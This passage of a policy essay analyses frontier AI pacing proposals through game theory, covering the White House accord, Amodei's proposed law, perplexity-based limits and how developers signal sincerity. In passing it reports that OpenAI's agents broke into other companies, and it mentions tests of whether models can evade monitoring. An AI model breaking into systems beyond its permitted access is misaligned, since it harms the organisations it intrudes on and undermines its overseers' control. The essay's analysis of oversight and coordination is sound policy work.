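They got little from governments. Seventeen days later, the developers signed the White House accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* lists the accord's four layers of control: internal monitoring, a team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and a board committee. None limits how fast a company develops AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

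According to The Western Journal, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, so no Chinese developer took part. If the race is a stag hunt, the signatures give each company little assurance that the others will slow down, because a company can keep every promise in the accord and still race.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a law for the most advanced AI developers. It would require them to assess risks, submit to testing and admit evaluators. Except for safety work, they would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. An agency could block models that crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei proposed no figures for the thresholds.

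The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers could raise the limits as safety improved. According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. We can't infer from this preference how likely they think a loss of control is, and the choice between racing and holding back depends on both.

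### Agreeing on what to measure

An agreed limit needs a measure that rivals can't easily get around. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using a model's perplexity after pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Developers would promise not to go below a certain level until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

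Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing its own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he doubted that perplexity would be enough, because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can make it much more capable after pretraining. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for four OpenAI models' pretraining loss, which is another way of expressing perplexity, and for their capability scores, which combine many tests.

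| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Rivals could all obey the limit and keep racing through reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that they could use the time to find better training methods. A developer determined to cheat could also distort the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing.

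Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and external auditors based on site. Developers would find this combination harder to cheat but also harder to negotiate, since each measure would burden some of them more than others. The policy analyst Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that calling for pacing frontier AI development is very easy, but defending any of the flawed ways of doing it is much harder.

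### Three objections

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. In remarks in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models businesses use.

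Amodei's law would apply only to the most advanced developers, so most of those small models would be exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes the founder of an AI video company, who makes a stronger version of the objection. He argues that rules for companies that can afford many lawyers let those companies write the rules and keep others out. That could happen, and an agreement to slow down could also become the kind of cartel that Olson described. But the waiting period would most burden the developer with the most capable model, so it would be an odd choice for a market leader that only wanted to hurt its challengers.

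The second objection is that China would not stop. President Trump gave this as his reason for not slowing down and said that whoever wins the race for superintelligence will win, according to *Marile companii americane din domeniul AI au semnat la Casa Albă*, an article on the Romanian news site Calea Europeană. Amodei accepts part of this objection. He rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep limits on chip exports.

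ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether Chinese developers could keep up their pace alone. Their models are about seven months behind American ones, but ChinaTalk estimates the gap would be 13 to 14 months if the developers could not learn from American work, for example by training on the outputs of American models. If American laboratories held back new models for six months, their Chinese rivals would go six months without new American models to learn from.

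In the example built on RAND's model, a country that holds back alone comes first 30 per cent of the time. If the United States could hold back alone and still come first 40 per cent of the time, China's gain from racing alone would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. That is less than the shared harm of 1, so China would do better to hold back if it expected the United States to do the same. The United States could still be tempted to race if China held back.

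However, ChinaTalk's estimate relies on little evidence. Anthropic also says, citing early evidence, that new safeguards have cut the data others harvest from its models by 90 to 99 per cent. If the safeguards last, China will already have lost much of this help, so an American slowdown will deprive it of less.

Accelerationists deny that a fast race is unwanted. Andreessen, who also warned about Chinese dominance, argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowdown of AI will result in deaths, because AI could prevent many common causes of death. Amodei also takes this concern seriously, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A developer with Andreessen's view prefers joint racing to joint restraint, so the game is what game theorists call deadlock.

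Delaying AI does harm, but that harm has a limit. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even if a year's delay caused all of those deaths, it would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. So an accelerationist who judges by the number of lives saved has to believe either that the danger is small or that delay would hardly reduce it. If that belief is mistaken, their apparent preference for racing is really an error about the technology.

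### Why "we would slow if others did" is cheap to say

In a stag hunt, a developer who says it would hold back if its rival did is telling the truth, because with the payoffs used at the start, it gets 4 from joint restraint and 3 from racing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, the statement is false unless something punishes cheating, but making it may still benefit the developer. If it persuades its rival to hold back and then races, it gets 4 instead of 2.

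In all four of the original tables, a developer is better off if its rival holds back, whatever it does itself. Even a developer with stag hunt payoffs that privately plans to race gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival believes its promise to hold back and does the same. A developer's call for others to slow down is therefore almost no evidence about its own payoffs.

Supporting an enforceable law reveals more, because the law would bind the supporter too.

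| Game | If sure that rivals hold back | If sure that rivals race | A law that makes everyone hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race | Better than the race |
| Stag hunt | Hold back | Race | Better than the race |
| Deadlock | Race | Race | Worse than the race |
| Harmony | Hold back | Hold back | Makes no difference |

Sincere support for such a law counts against deadlock, unless the developer expects the law to fail or to hurt its rivals more. It doesn't show whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. To tell those apart, we would need to see what a developer does when it is confident that its rivals are holding back and that it wouldn't be punished for speeding up. A developer that fears retaliation may hold back even in a prisoner's dilemma, so what it does in secret would be the best evidence. If evaluators found that a developer had secretly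 started a large training run during an agreed pause, that would be strong evidence against a stag hunt.

Developers who sincerely say they would slow down can also fail to do so. If a laboratory has four rivals and thinks each is 80 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all four will hold back is only 41 per cent. In the original stag hunt, a developer needs to be more than 50 per cent sure. If one developer racing is enough to defeat joint restraint, all five may therefore race even though each meant what it said.

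Openness is harder to fake than a promise, because a developer that planned to cheat would want inspectors at its rivals' offices but not at its own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that Anthropic let outsiders in but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could speed up other developers. Wary rivals in a stag hunt would have good reason to withhold such details, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could use the same explanation as an excuse. OpenAI accepted a similar competitive disadvantage when it published its perplexity figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

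Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* could provide a more direct test. It reports how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power, and says these figures should change if developers coordinated on a slower pace. If developers agreed to slow down and Anthropic's figures stayed the same, outsiders would have reason to doubt that the company had slowed down.

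### What developers have given up

Some developers have held back without waiting for an agreement. Besides the pause in July, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and said this set it back competitively. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also imposed a 14-day wait before any new model that advances the frontier can be used in research on more capable successors. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up about half of a three-month lead.

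Critics doubt that these steps set the developers back much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic's commercial products came out as usual. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) says that smaller-scale research has also continued, which makes up for some of the delay. Some outside evidence for the delay comes from Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing, which mentioned it and where a false statement would carry legal risk.

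In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day rule is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would need six more generations of models to become extremely dangerous. The rule would then add at most 84 days in total. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from Congress would add 12 to 18 months over the same six generations.

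Even a small unilateral delay needs explaining, because holding back while a rival races is a mistake in every game except harmony. One explanation is that some caution is good for business. Anthropic used part of its delay to protect the new model from theft, which is in its own interest whatever its rivals do. Amodei also describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract talented staff. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, competition can make adopting safety measures a harmony game when they require little sacrifice.

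Anthropic's method of encouraging other companies to compete on safety is less likely to work for expensive measures. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety.

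The timing of the pauses suggests that beliefs about danger also matter. OpenAI stopped training after its agents broke into other companies. Amodei, whose company had dropped its pause pledge in February, cited the same incident when he called for a slower pace in September. In a prisoner's dilemma where the danger cancels out of the comparison between pausing and continuing, bad news would not have changed either company's choice. Such news could change the choice if the developers had underestimated the danger, or if it raised the expected shared harm enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

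Some people inside the industry describe a pressure that no single company controls. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes a writer who says some AI developers want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop by themselves. In the same post, an OpenAI employee known as roon remarks that organisations end up speeding up the arrival of advanced AI, whatever their original goal. This is close to the selection that Alchian and Dafoe describe, although remarks from a few developers are weak evidence that it is happening.

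Critics of Anthropic's delay have contrasted it with Google's release of four new models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases came before Amodei's announcement of 30 November, so they were not a response to it. Rivals' actions before January will be more informative. If OpenAI or Google postponed a large training run without a law or agreement requiring it, a simple prisoner's dilemma would be a poor explanation. If they used the six weeks to get ahead, that would fit either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt in which they doubted that Anthropic had slowed down.
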